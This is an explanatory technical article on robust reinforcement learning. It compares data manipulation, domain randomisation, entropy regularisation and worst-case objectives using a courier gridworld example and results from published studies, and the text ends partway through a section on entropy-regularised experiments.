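# Data manipulation, entropy regularisation and risk-sensitivity as approaches to robust reinforcement learning

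## What it means for a trained agent to be robust

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act to collect as much reward as possible. It is best known for programs that play backgammon and Go, and engineers also use it to control robots and dispatch vehicles. Agents usually train in a simulator or on past data and are then used elsewhere. Robust reinforcement learning is the study of how to train agents that keep performing well when the conditions they are used in differ from those they were trained in. Some methods rebuild the whole training procedure, while others take less effort and change only the data, the reward or the objective of a standard algorithm.

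### A courier in a grid

*Risk-Sensitive Soft Actor-Critic for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning under Distribution Shifts* (Enders, Harrison and Schiffer, 2024) compares data manipulation, entropy regularisation and risk-sensitivity on a delivery task that stands in for problems such as ride-hailing and ambulance dispatch. A courier works on a five-by-five grid with a depot in one cell. Parcels appear at random, more often in some cells than in others, and disappear if the courier doesn't collect them within ten time steps. The courier carries one parcel at a time, and at each step it can stay put or move one cell up, down, left or right. Each move reduces the reward by 1, and each delivery to the depot adds 15.

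The *state* is everything about the present that affects what happens next. For the courier, this is where it stands, whether it has a parcel, where the waiting parcels are and how long each has left. An *action* is one of the five choices, a *reward* is the number the agent receives after an action, and a *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in each state. The *dynamics* are the probabilities of each next state after an action. In the courier's case, movement is predictable (a step left leads to the block on the left) and the arrival of new parcels is random. The states, actions, rewards and dynamics together make up a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

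The *return* of an episode is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards discounted. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, for some γ a little below 1. Suppose the courier leaves the depot for a parcel three blocks away and brings it back. Each of the six moves has a reward of −1 and the delivery adds 15, so the undiscounted return is 9. With γ = 0.99 the return is 8.41, and with γ = 0.9 it is only 4.17, because the 15 comes at the end. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, writes R(π, P) for the average return of a policy π under dynamics P. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the π that maximises R(π, P) for one given P.

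Most algorithms get there through the *action value* Q(s, a), the average return that follows if the agent takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. The Bellman equation ties each action value to the values one step later:

Q(s, a) = E[ r(s, a, s′) + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ], where s′ is the random next state.

When the courier has a parcel and is one block from the depot, the step into the depot is worth 14, ignoring anything the courier earns afterwards. From two blocks away, the step towards the depot is worth −1 + 0.99 × 14 = 12.86, and the values from farther away follow in the same way. Grand-Clément gives the standard proof that, with finitely many states and actions, such an equation has exactly one solution and an agent that always takes an action with the highest value is optimal.

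The expectation in the equation is over next states drawn from P, the training dynamics, so every action value describes that one town. If the parcels start to appear in other blocks, the values will be out of date, but the agent will keep acting on them.

### Soft actor-critic

Q is too large to tabulate in problems of realistic size, so neural networks estimate it. Soft actor-critic (SAC), the algorithm that Enders and colleagues start from, trains two kinds of network: a critic, which estimates Q for each action in a given state, and an actor, which assigns each action a probability. Each step of experience (state, action, reward, next state) is stored in a replay buffer. Training draws random batches from this buffer, so a single walk across town can be used in many updates. An update moves the critic's estimate towards the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, calculated with the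 stored reward and next state, and shifts the actor's probabilities towards actions with high estimates. In practice, SAC trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, because a single critic's estimate tends to be too high.

The "soft" in soft actor-critic (SAC) refers to an entropy bonus. Policy entropy, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), measures how randomly the agent chooses its action in a state. It is 0 if the courier is certain to go left, and log 5, about 1.61, if all five actions are equally likely. SAC adds α times the entropy to the reward at every step, where α is the entropy coefficient. The bonus is usually meant to encourage exploration, because a courier that settles on the first profitable route it finds may never discover a better one.

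### What can change

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions in which an agent is trained and those in which it is used, but the term does not specify which conditions differ. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, divide one step of interaction into five components, each with its own probability distribution, and define a shift as a change in at least one of these distributions.

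| What changes | Distribution | An example for the courier |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | p(s₀) | The day begins in a far corner, not at the depot |
| Observations | p(o given s) | The courier's map is off by one block |
| Execution of the policy | π(a given s, o) | The network runs at lower numerical precision |
| Dynamics | p(s′ given s, a) | Some streets close |
| Rewards | p(r given s, a, s′) | A delivery earns 10 where it used to earn 15 |

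Two common kinds of shift have no row of their own. When the courier chooses left but slips to the right, Wibowo and colleagues count this as a change in the dynamics, because the same choice had a different consequence. Changes in demand belong in the same row, since the place where the next parcel appears is part of the next state. These count as shifts only if the probabilities have changed, so a morning with twice the usual number of parcels is not a shift if it was just as likely before.

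Calling a method robust tells readers very little unless the change it is robust to is also named. On a simulated running task from the benchmark Robust Gymnasium, the widely used algorithm PPO scored 5,751 without disturbance. Random noise of standard deviation 0.10 reduced the score to 901 when added to its observations and to 3,790 when added to its actions. Wibowo and colleagues point out that equal standard deviations need not mean equally severe disturbances, so this comparison is only suggestive. Their own grid experiment provides stronger evidence. When stationary obstacles began to move, PPO suffered more than from any other change, while DQN, another standard algorithm, recovered better than from any other change.

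Those agents went on learning after the change. An agent whose policy is fixed after training cannot adapt in this way, and *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gave an early demonstration of how badly it can do. In one of its environments, the agent must cross a lake of lava by a bridge. Reaching the goal earns 50 points, each step loses 1, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. In the test, the bridge was one cell higher or lower than in training. After a million training steps, Rainbow and A2C, two leading algorithms of the day, averaged test returns of −72.5 and −78.5, although any agent that reached the goal in under 50 steps would have finished above zero. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall until the episode ended.

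The figures are dated and come from small networks trained on only one layout, but the likely mechanism is still relevant. In training, the rules "cross where the bridge is" and "go up, then right" earn the same reward, so the reward does not favour the one that would still work in the test. In 2017, Leike and colleagues already noted that training on many layouts would have made the test far less demanding, and they named risk-sensitive and entropy-regularised control as promising directions.

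### The worst case and the practical aim

Theory has an exact definition of robustness. Fix an *uncertainty set* 𝒫, the collection of dynamics against which the policy should hold up, and look for the policy whose return under the least favourable member is highest:

max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P).

Grand-Clément describes this as a game in which the agent picks a policy, and then an imaginary opponent, often called Nature, picks the dynamics under which that policy performs worst.

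A small example, adapted from one of Grand-Clément's, illustrates the definition. Two streets lead out of the depot, and on each trip exactly one is open, the left with probability p and the right otherwise. In training p = 1, so a courier that always goes left gets through on every trip, but it would never get through if p turned out to be 0. If the uncertainty set contains both possibilities, the best policy without memory is to toss a coin at the depot, which gets through half the time whatever p is. This courier would therefore miss half its deliveries in the town where it trained. The result also depends heavily on the uncertainty set. If p can only lie between 0.6 and 1, always going left is worst-case optimal again, with a guaranteed success rate of 60%.

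Large uncertainty sets lead to absurdly cautious policies. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) studies sets of all dynamics within a given Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another) of the training dynamics. Once the permitted divergence reaches log(1/p_min), where p_min is the smallest positive transition probability, the worst case puts all the probability on the worst possible next state. With p_min = 0.05, this happens at a divergence of about 3.0. For a courier on an empty grid, the worst next state is another empty grid, and a courier that plans for this at every step does best by never leaving the depot. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) objects more generally that worst-case analysis is too pessimistic because it assumes a hostile environment, whereas customers who move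 house, for example, are not trying to harm the courier.

What a delivery firm wants is looser: good returns under the shifts that might plausibly come, without giving up much in the town it trained for. Enders and colleagues call this exchange the *consistency-robustness trade-off*, where consistency means high returns on the training distribution. One way to put a number on it is a weighted average,

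w × (return on the training distribution) + (1 − w) × (average return under shift),

with w set by how much the firm cares about ordinary days. This is a different criterion from the worst case, and it can pick different policies. In the two-street town, with p = 1 in training and p = 0 after the shift, the weighted average is a straight line in the probability of going left. Its best policy is therefore always-left or always-right, depending on w. The coin toss, which was the right answer to the worst-case question, never does better than tie.

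### Chance and ignorance

A courier agent can have a bad day because no parcels appeared, even though it knew the odds perfectly, or because the odds were different from the ones it had learned. The first kind of uncertainty is called aleatoric, or chance, and the second epistemic, or ignorance. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) gives the example of an agent designed to play arcade games. The designer's uncertainty about which game the agent will face is ignorance, and if the game is Tetris, the shape of the next piece is chance. More data reduces ignorance, but *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) notes that chance remains even for someone with perfect knowledge of the decision process.

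The uncertainty set combines chance and ignorance. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) describes this as ignorance about chance, because the next state is random and the planner knows only that its probabilities lie in a set. The two-street town shows why the distinction matters. If p is either 0 or 1 and never changes, a courier with a memory needs the coin only once, because it sees whether it got through and can take the open street from then on. Grand-Clément uses the example to prove that the best robust policy may have to depend on the past. Memory would not help the courier predict where the next parcel will appear, because that is random.

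An agent can also be cautious about what it doesn't know without assuming the worst case. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) treats the unknown transition probabilities as random variables and applies a risk measure to the resulting returns. Under technical conditions on the risk measure, however, only three choices allow the problem to be solved one step at a time, as the Bellman equation does: assuming the worst, assuming the best, or taking the average. This partly explains why theorists keep returning to the worst case.

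The distinction also matters for methods that need little extra computation. An agent trained in a simulator with fixed dynamics encounters only random variation under those dynamics. A risk-averse objective will lead it to guard against unlucky runs of parcels in the familiar town, but showing that this helps in an unfamiliar town requires a further argument.

### Why anyone wants a cheap remedy

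The worst-case objective is hard to compute exactly. Grand-Clément shows that, for a general uncertainty set, even computing the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every instance. The proof recasts the problem of finding a round trip that visits every node of a network once as the problem of finding Nature's best move. People usually avoid this difficulty by assuming *rectangularity*, which means that Nature chooses the transitions out of each state independently of all the others. A Bellman-type equation then works again. But this assumption also lets Nature place the parcels according to where the courier is standing, always at the far end of town, which no real shift in demand would do.

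Neural networks make robust training harder. Optimising directly for the worst case requires an inner search for the environment that is worst for the current policy, and an outer loop that repeatedly improves the policy against it. The inner search can take the form of a second agent, an adversary that learns to disturb the first. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, describe the nested problems as computationally demanding, and training against adversaries as often unstable. Their method adds a network that sets how much weight training gives to bad outcomes, and a collection of simulators with varied physics, which the algorithm keeps reweighting towards those where the policy does badly. Enders and colleagues have similar complaints, but restrict themselves to methods that fit onto an existing algorithm with little extra work.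 Kim and Sreenath doubt that this is enough. In their view, domain randomisation, the best-known of the simple methods, which draws the simulator's parameters at random during training, often gives inefficient or over-cautious policies.

Three remedies require little extra effort. *Data manipulation* alters the training data or the simulator, for instance by moving some of the parcels to random blocks, so that the agent experiences some variety before the environment shifts. *Entropy regularisation* keeps the entropy bonus until the end of training, so that the final policy spreads its choices over several actions. *Risk-sensitive learning* replaces the average return with an objective, such as the entropic risk measure, that penalises policies whose returns vary widely.

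## The case for changing the training data

The argument for data manipulation is that agents do well in situations like those they have practised, so they should practise in a wider range of situations. For example, a courier agent that has only collected parcels in the western blocks of a town has had no reason to learn its way around the eastern ones. If the designer can guess even roughly how the town might change, they can add some of those changes to the training data without altering the learning algorithm.

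The training conditions do not have to match the real ones for this to work. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as widening the simulated conditions until they include the real ones. The new town would then be another variation on the towns the agent trained on.

### An average over environments

Let ξ stand for whatever the designer varies, such as friction or the map of demand, and let ν be the distribution from which the designer draws it. Each ξ gives its own dynamics P_ξ. The agent's objective becomes

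max over π of E over ξ ~ ν of R(π, P_ξ),

which is the form in Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*. In practice, the program draws a ξ, runs an episode, updates the agent as usual and draws again.

This objective gives no guarantee about the worst environment. If the left street in the two-street town is the open one with probability 0.8 under ν, a courier without memory learns to always go left, although tossing a coin is optimal under the worst-case objective. An average-case agent can fail completely in an environment that is rare under ν if it does well enough elsewhere, so its robustness depends mostly on the choice of ν.

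### Altering what the agent sees

*Observation augmentation* changes the agent's input and leaves the situation behind it alone. Suppose the courier works from an overhead picture of the town. If the picture shifts by a few pixels, the right move is still the right move, so the designer gets a second training example at almost no cost. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the requirement on a transformation f as

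Q(s, a) = Q(f(s), a) and π(a|s) = π(a|f(s)), for every state and action.

The program randomly crops or shifts the images in each batch from the replay buffer, then updates the networks on the altered images with the original actions and rewards. RAD, from 2020, does little more than this. DrQ, from the same year, makes several altered copies of each image and averages over them in both the critic's estimate and its target, so that one odd crop has less influence. A later method, DrAC, adds a penalty when the networks' outputs for the original and altered images differ.

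The two equations also show how the technique can go wrong. A mirror image of the town swaps left and right, so the stored action now sends the courier the wrong way. A crop at the edge of the map may remove the only parcel. Echchahed and Castro warn that strong augmentations can make the value estimates noisy, and that badly chosen ones can interfere with learning features the task depends on. Even a courier that handles shifted pictures perfectly has not learned how to deal with closed streets.

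### Noise and mixing

A cruder approach is to add random numbers, or noise, to the data. In *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019) used PPO to train a simulated two-legged robot to walk, with 12 random seeds per setting, and then tested it with noise. Under strong noise on its actions, the agent trained without noise scored 920 on average, while an agent trained with half as much noise scored 1,952. Under strong noise on its observations, the scores were 938 and 1,304.

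Varying the physics did less for the same robot. Zhao and colleagues drew new values for the robot's mass, friction, gravity and wind in each training episode, then tested it on newly drawn values. When the test values varied as widely as the training values, the agent trained on varied physics scored 2,985 and the ordinary agent 3,229. When they varied twice as widely, the scores were almost equal, at 2,468 and 2,462. Varied physics did help on average across all five of the study's tasks, so the walking robot may be an unlucky case. Still, its results show that training on varied conditions does not always produce a policy that handles them.

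Noise can also raise scores for reasons unrelated to shift. In *Simple Noisy Environment Augmentation for Reinforcement Learning*, Khraishi and Okhrati (2023) tried nine kinds of noise at six different rates and tested every agent in an environment without noise. On one running task, SAC's average return rose from 9,515 to 11,772 when they added random numbers no larger than 0.001 to its rewards. This was the best result from many settings, and it was averaged over only five seeds, so it probably overstates the benefit. It also does not measure robustness, because the test contained no shift.

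Mixing goes further than noise and builds new examples out of old ones. Gao, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *Improving Generalization and Robustness in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Boundary-Aware Data Augmentation*, studied agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded steps, with no simulator to generate more. They kept 10% of the recordings for 12 simulated walking, hopping and running tasks and added up the scores:

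| Treatment of the data | Total score |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 529.6 |
| Random noise on the states | 525.4 |
| Blends of two randomly chosen steps | 383.4 |
| Blends of neighbouring steps only | about 620 |
| Ten times as much real data | 849.9 |

Blending random pairs of steps substantially lowered scores because it can produce steps unlike any real one. Averaging a courier in the north-west corner who has a parcel with one in the south-east corner who has none gives a courier in the middle of town with half a parcel. Gao and colleagues derive a bound on the error in the blended dynamics that grows with the distance between the two states, so their method blends only steps that are close together, either in time or in state. These scores, which come from the undisturbed tasks, show that altered data can replace some missing data, but that altering data carelessly gives worse results than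 leaving it unaltered.

### Twenty-five delivery zones

Replacing part of the data is easiest to follow with numbers. Treat the 25 blocks of the courier's grid as delivery zones, and let the designer redraw 40% of the parcels uniformly, so that each zone receives 4% of the redrawn ones. A zone that had a share q of the demand now has

0.6 × q + 0.4 × 4%.

A zone with 1% of the demand rises to 0.6% + 1.6% = 2.2%, a zone with no parcels rises to 1.6%, and a zone with 16% falls to 11.2%.

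In 100,000 training parcels, the 1% zone now supplies 2,200 examples instead of 1,000, and the 16% zone supplies 11,200 instead of 16,000. As a rule of thumb, random error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples, so the error falls by about a third in the rare zone and grows by about a fifth in the busy zone. That looks like a good trade, since the busy zone had more examples than it needed.

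Another drawback, which extra data can't remove, is that the agent now learns the best behaviour for a town that doesn't exist. Suppose five zones have 16% of the demand each and the other twenty have 1% each. Each row of the grid contains one busy zone. Four of these are in the westernmost column, and the fifth is in the column next to it. Every row has the same total demand, so the middle row is always the best one for an idle courier to wait in, and only the choice of column matters. The table gives the average number of east–west moves to the next parcel.

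| Demand | Waiting in the first column | Waiting in the second column |
|---|---|---|
| The real town | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Training data with 40% redrawn | 1.19 | 1.13 |
| Equal in all 25 zones | 2.00 | 1.40 |

An agent that trains on the real demand should learn to wait in the first column, and one that trains on the altered data should learn to wait in the second. The second agent makes 0.30 more moves per parcel than the first if demand stays the same, but 0.60 fewer if it evens out completely. If less than a third of the parcels are redrawn, the first column remains the better place to wait even in the altered data, so the courier gains no such protection against a change in demand.

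Redrawing parcels one at a time gives the agent a single town with more even demand. The designer could instead draw a new map of demand each morning and keep it all day. The agent would then meet many different towns, and if it had a memory, it could work out by noon where that day's parcels were coming from.

### Domain randomisation

Roboticists use domain randomisation to move policies from simulators to real machines. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) traces how it developed. In 2017, Tobin and colleagues trained an object detector entirely on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions, and it located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. A year later, Peng and colleagues varied mass, friction, damping and delay, and a real robot arm then pushed objects into place without further training.

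Several variants try to automate the choice of randomisation ranges. Automatic domain randomisation starts training with narrow ranges and widens them as the policy improves. OpenAI used it in 2019 to train a robot hand to handle a Rubik's Cube. Adaptive methods run the policy on the real machine and adjust the ranges until the simulated and real results agree. More recently, language models have set the ranges, and in one system, DrEureka, the results matched those of human designers.

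Adversarial variants shift the objective from average performance towards the worst case. EPOpt maximises the average return over the fraction of simulators where the policy performs worst, and another method trains an adversary to push the robot off balance. He and Xu conclude that this caution helps when the target is unknown and failure has serious consequences, but otherwise lowers performance unnecessarily.

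*GzDRL* (Haridevan, Kang and Shan, 2026) recently tested the plain version by training a simulated quadrotor drone to balance an inverted pendulum in Gazebo, a standard robotics simulator. One policy trained with fixed physics. The other trained with mass, inertia and motor response times that were each rescaled every ten episodes by a random factor between 0.9 and 1.1. Over 1,000 test episodes with randomised physics, the first policy averaged a reward of 440 and the second 643, or 46% more. During training, the second policy earned slightly less than the first (398 against 428), as one would expect from a harder task.

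The gain is large for such a narrow range. The spreads are wide (±176 and ±232), but on a simpler hovering task in the same study, runs that differed only in random seed varied by about 7%, so luck in training is unlikely to explain a 46% gap. A more serious limitation is that Haridevan and colleagues give no separate range for the test episodes. The randomised policy probably faced the same variations in testing as in training, so the result confirms that training on those variations helps but doesn't show how the policy would perform if the mass were off by 30%.

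Jin and colleagues asked which variations matter. They trained a robot with two arms on five tasks, such as stacking bowls and pressing a bell, always with 100 simulated demonstrations per task, and ran more than 10,000 trials on the real machine. The averages over the five tasks were:

| Varied in training | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.2% |
| Clutter on the table | 8.4% |
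| Lighting | 12.9% |
| Background textures | 15.4% |
| Camera position | 20.8% |
| Table height | 26.6% |
| All five | 37.8% |

Every policy was trained on the same number of demonstrations, so the differences between the policies come from how varied those demonstrations were. Table height was the most useful factor to vary, and unlike new wallpaper, a higher table requires the arms to move differently.

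These policies learned by imitating demonstrations, so the ranking may not carry over to reinforcement learning. Jin and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment with reinforcement learning. Policies trained by imitation alone succeeded in 5.6% of real trials. Further training by reinforcement learning in an unvaried simulator raised this to 33.4%, and randomising the simulator during that training raised it to 42.8%. Randomisation helped on all five tasks, but most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

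The wider evidence in robotics is weaker than the number of success stories suggests. He and Xu graded one claim from each of 185 papers on transfer in robot learning. Only 15 had both a proper comparison and a report of how much the results varied, and they found no independent replications.

### An early comparison with worst-case training

*Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2019) compares training for the average case with training for the worst case. The robust agent acted in one simulator, but at each update it computed the next state under three versions of the physics (three pole lengths, for example) and learned from the lowest of the resulting values.

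To test whether this agent did better only because it saw more data, Mankowitz and colleagues gave an ordinary agent three times as many episodes. The extra episodes did not help and sometimes hurt, because the agent overfitted to its one simulator. They also tried domain randomisation over the same three versions, and it did clearly worse than worst-case training on both tasks they checked, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a pendulum. With 100 versions of the pendulum, randomisation improved but still did not beat the robust agent.

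A compromise agent learned from the average of the three values. It beat the worst-case agent when the test was close to the training conditions and fell behind as the changes grew, as expected from their different objectives. The tasks were small, and the experimenters chose both the training and the test values by hand, so the result is weak evidence about current systems. It does show that training on an average over a few environments can produce a less robust agent than training for the worst case.

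### What the designer needs

Data manipulation requires data or a simulator that the designer can change. Enders and colleagues report good results from it but consider it less generally applicable than entropy regularisation or risk-sensitivity. If a firm has only last year's delivery records and moves a parcel in them, the courier's recorded route no longer makes sense. Blending neighbouring steps, as Gao and colleagues do, partly addresses this problem. Another partial solution is to build a simulator. He and Xu describe RialTo, a system that scans a real room, reconstructs it in simulation and trains the robot there. Across eight tasks, its success rate was more than 67 percentage points above that of a policy that only imitated demonstrations.

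The network may also lack the capacity to learn the wider problem. Direct evidence for this is scarce, and the closest result suggests otherwise, since Zhao and colleagues found that networks with 16 units per layer often generalised better than networks with 64. There is better evidence that training becomes harder. When they added noise to the walking robot's observations, its training return fell from 3,129 to 1,424, and on some tasks such noise made learning more likely to fail altogether. Starting with narrow ranges and widening them eases this problem, and fast simulators make the extra training practical. By 2022, one group could train a four-legged robot to walk on flat ground in under four minutes by simulating thousands of copies at once.

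A lack of information can look like a lack of capacity. The courier that waits in the second column loses 0.30 moves per parcel in the unchanged town, and a larger network would not recover them, because its input doesn't indicate which town the courier is in. Memory can supply this information when the environment stays the same for a whole episode. He and Xu give the example of a humanoid robot whose network received its recent observations and actions as input. After training in randomised simulators, the robot walked outdoors and adjusted to disturbances without any change to the network's weights.

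The hardest requirement is knowing what to vary. Adding clutter to the table improved Jin and colleagues' result by barely one percentage point, so a designer who varied only clutter would have learned little about the value of randomisation. When Tan and colleagues moved a walking policy to a real four-legged robot in 2018, they had to improve the simulator's model of the motors as well as vary the physics. Varying everything does not solve the problem either. Fickinger and colleagues cite a bound on how far a policy trained by uniform randomisation over M separate simulators can fall short of the best policy for the real system. The bound grows roughly as M³, so doubling the number of simulators weakens the guarantee about eightfold. Actual performance may be much better than the bound implies, but the guarantee becomes weak when a designer tries to cover every possibility.

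This requirement also applies to worst-case training. Mankowitz and colleagues tested a pendulum at lengths of 1.5 to 1.7 metres, and their robust agent did better the closer the longest pendulum in its training was to those lengths.

The best reply is to let real data choose the distribution. Fickinger and colleagues analyse a method that takes recorded steps (s, a, s′) from the real system and looks for the distribution p over simulators that maximises

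the sum over recorded steps of log E over ξ ~ p of P_ξ(s′ | s, a).

For each recorded step, the program calculates the step's average probability across the simulators in p. It chooses the p that makes the whole record most probable, and the agent then trains on simulators drawn from that p. Suppose ξ is the probability that the left street is open, and it was open on 80 of 100 recorded trips. If q is the average of ξ under p, the probability of the record is proportional to q^80 × (1 − q)^20, which is highest at q = 0.8.

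Fickinger and colleagues prove that, as the record grows, the fitted distribution approaches the true parameters and its spread shrinks to zero. The proof assumes that the real system is one of the candidate simulators, that every recorded step has some minimum probability under every candidate distribution, and that only the true parameters, with no spread, reproduce the real dynamics. The last assumption is a strong one, and it fails in the street example, where every p with an average of 0.8 fits the record equally well. Judged one trip at a time, a street that is open on each trip with probability 0.8 looks the same as a street that is open all day on 80% of days and closed all day on the rest.

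Where the theorem holds, it also shows where the reply falls short. A distribution with no spread is a single simulator, so an agent that trains on it is again practising under only one set of conditions. That is a good outcome if the only worry was that the simulator was wrong about the present. If demand may change next year, the designer can use this year's records to decide where to centre the distribution, but still has to decide how wide to make it.

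## The case for entropy regularisation

Varying the training data only helps if the designer has some idea of what might change. Entropy regularisation does not require this knowledge, because an agent that has kept using several actions already takes some others when the best one stops working. SAC already includes the entropy bonus, so the designer only has to decide how large to make it and whether to keep it until the end of training.

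### The maximum-entropy objective

With the bonus written out, the maximum-entropy objective is

max over π of E[ Σ over t of γ^t × ( r(s_t, a_t) + α × H(π(·|s_t)) ) ],

where H(π(·|s)) is the policy entropy in state s. Because the sum runs over the whole episode, the agent also gains by moving to states where it can afford to be random later. (A bonus for state entropy, which measures how evenly the agent spreads its visits over states, is a different objective.)

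For a single decision, the agent chooses probabilities π(a), adding up to 1, that maximise

Σ π(a) Q(a) − α Σ π(a) log π(a).

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(a), which is Q(a) − α log π(a) − α, must be the same for every action. So log π(a) equals Q(a)/α plus a constant, and

π(a) = exp(Q(a)/α) / Σ over b of exp(Q(b)/α).

Substituting these probabilities into the objective gives its maximum value, α log Σ exp(Q(b)/α). This "log-sum-exp" is a softened version of the largest Q, which it slightly exceeds and approaches as α shrinks. With many states, the same formula holds in each state, and Q includes later rewards and later entropy.

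Suppose two actions earn 1 and 0.8, and α = 0.2. Then exp(1/0.2) = 148.4 and exp(0.8/0.2) = 54.6, so the entropy-regularised agent takes the first action with probability 0.73 and the second with probability 0.27. Its average reward is 0.95, compared with 1 for an agent that always takes the first action. If the first reward falls to 0 after training, the agent that always takes the first action gets 0, while the entropy-regularised agent gets an average of 0.27 × 0.8, or about 0.22.

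Randomness is useful when the designer does not know which action will fail. If the designer knew that the first action would fail, they would train the agent to take the second and earn 0.8.

### Why the bonus is a worst case over rewards

In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can beat any player who always chooses rock. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019) uses this example to explain why random policies are harder to exploit, an intuition that can be stated exactly.

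Imagine an adversary that sees the policy and then subtracts an amount Δ(a) from the reward of each action, where a negative Δ(a) is an increase. Without a limit, it would make every reward infinitely bad, so it pays a charge, which goes to the agent. With n actions, the agent's score is

min over Δ of [ Σ π(a) (r(a) − Δ(a)) + α log( (1/n) Σ exp(Δ(a)/α) ) ].

Raising Δ(a) by a small unit costs the agent π(a) units of reward and adds exp(Δ(a)/α) / Σ exp(Δ(b)/α) units to the charge. The adversary stops where the two are equal, which happens when exp(Δ(a)/α) is proportional to π(a). Choosing the constant so that the charge is zero gives

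Δ(a) = α log( n × π(a) ).

The adversary therefore lowers the reward of any action that the policy takes more often than a uniform choice would, and raises the others. Substituting this Δ into the score leaves

Σ π(a) r(a) + α H(π) − α log n.

The last term is the same for every policy, so the policy with the best worst case also maximises reward plus entropy. Log-sum-exp is the convex conjugate of negative entropy, so an optimisation of this kind turns either function into the other.

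In the two-action example, the adversary lowers the first reward by 0.076 and raises the second by 0.124. Both rewards become 0.924, so the agent no longer has a reason to prefer either action.

*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) shows why the charge should use an average over actions. With a plain sum, which corresponds to entropy without the constant, the worst-case change is Δ(a) = α log π(a). This is never positive, so the adversary can only raise rewards. An earlier analysis used the plain sum and reached the odd conclusion that a larger α might make a policy less robust. With the average, a larger α allows the adversary a wider range of reward changes, as one would expect. The two versions have the same optimal policy and differ only in the guarantee.

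The guarantee holds for any change in rewards, but it can be loose. The agent's return is at least 0.924 minus the penalty for the change. When the first reward falls from 1 to 0 and the second stays the same, the penalty is 0.2 × log((e⁵ + 1)/2) = 0.863, so the guaranteed return is only 0.06, while the agent actually gets 0.22. Changes with no penalty cannot lower any reward by more than α log n, which is 0.14 here. For a fall of 1 to carry no penalty, α would have to exceed 1.44, and the policy would then choose between the two actions almost evenly.

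### From rewards to dynamics

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, extend the argument to changes in the dynamics. Their theorem applies to an altered reward,

r̄(s, a) = (1/T) log r(s, a) + H(s′|s, a),

where T is the number of steps in an episode and the second term is the entropy of the next state.

The logarithm comes from the proof. To calculate the return under changed dynamics p̃ from episodes that follow the training dynamics p, one weights each episode by the product of p̃/p over its steps. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, which gives a lower bound. Each step then has its own term, log p − log p̃, which plays the part of Δ, and the argument about entropy and log-sum-exp applies again. For all dynamics p̃ within a distance ε of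 p, the result is

return under p̃ ≥ T × exp( J(π; p, r̄) − ε ),

where J is the maximum-entropy objective with α = 1 and no discounting. With finitely many states and actions, the distance is the average over episodes of

Σ over t of log Σ over a′, s′ of p(s′|s_t, a′) / p̃(s′|s_t, a′),

which is large when transitions that were common in training become rare.

The published inequality is wrong because it leaves out ε. A counterexample has one state, one step and two actions that each earn 1. The dynamics cannot change, and choosing between the actions by coin toss earns 1, or 1.69 with the entropy bonus, but the published bound is 2. The smallest ε that admits the unchanged dynamics is log 2, which makes the corrected bound exactly 1. The correction does not undermine the main idea, because for a fixed ε the policy that maximises the entropy objective still maximises the bound.

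The correction changes how to interpret the size of the uncertainty set. Eysenbach and Levine put ε at no less than T times the average policy entropy, and conclude that a larger α gives a larger set. In the corrected bound, a designer can choose any ε, but the guarantee weakens unless each unit of ε is offset by a unit of entropy. In Eysenbach and Levine's example of a system with normally distributed noise, the set excludes a steady push that adds no noise. A sideways shift of size b adds ½b² to the distance, but the distance is infinite unless the new dynamics are also noisier than the old ones.

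The logarithm also requires every reward to be positive, but the courier loses 1 for each move. Adding 2 to every reward makes them all positive, so a plain move earns 1, standing still earns 2 and the move that completes a delivery earns 16. The logarithms of these rewards are 0, 0.69 and 2.77. Fetching a parcel from three blocks away takes six moves and earns 2.77 on this scale, while standing still for six steps earns 4.16, so the altered reward favours staying at the depot. Adding a much larger constant removes this distortion, but the constant then makes up most of the return in the guarantee.

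Eysenbach and Levine also acknowledge that calculating the next-state entropy requires a good model of the dynamics. This term can be ignored only when every state is equally unpredictable. The theorem is best read as a partial explanation of why entropy-regularised agents often cope with disturbances. An impossibility theorem, discussed in a later section, limits how far such guarantees can be extended.

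### Barriers, pucks and pegs

The experiments in the same paper are easier to interpret. In one, a simulated robot arm pushes a puck to a goal. Eysenbach and Levine trained one agent with α = 0.01 and another, using the same code, with α = 0.00001. They put a barrier of three blocks, each 3 centimetres wide, across the usual route and ran 100 test episodes. The agent with the larger α had learned many routes and often got the puck round the barrier, while the other almost always hit it.

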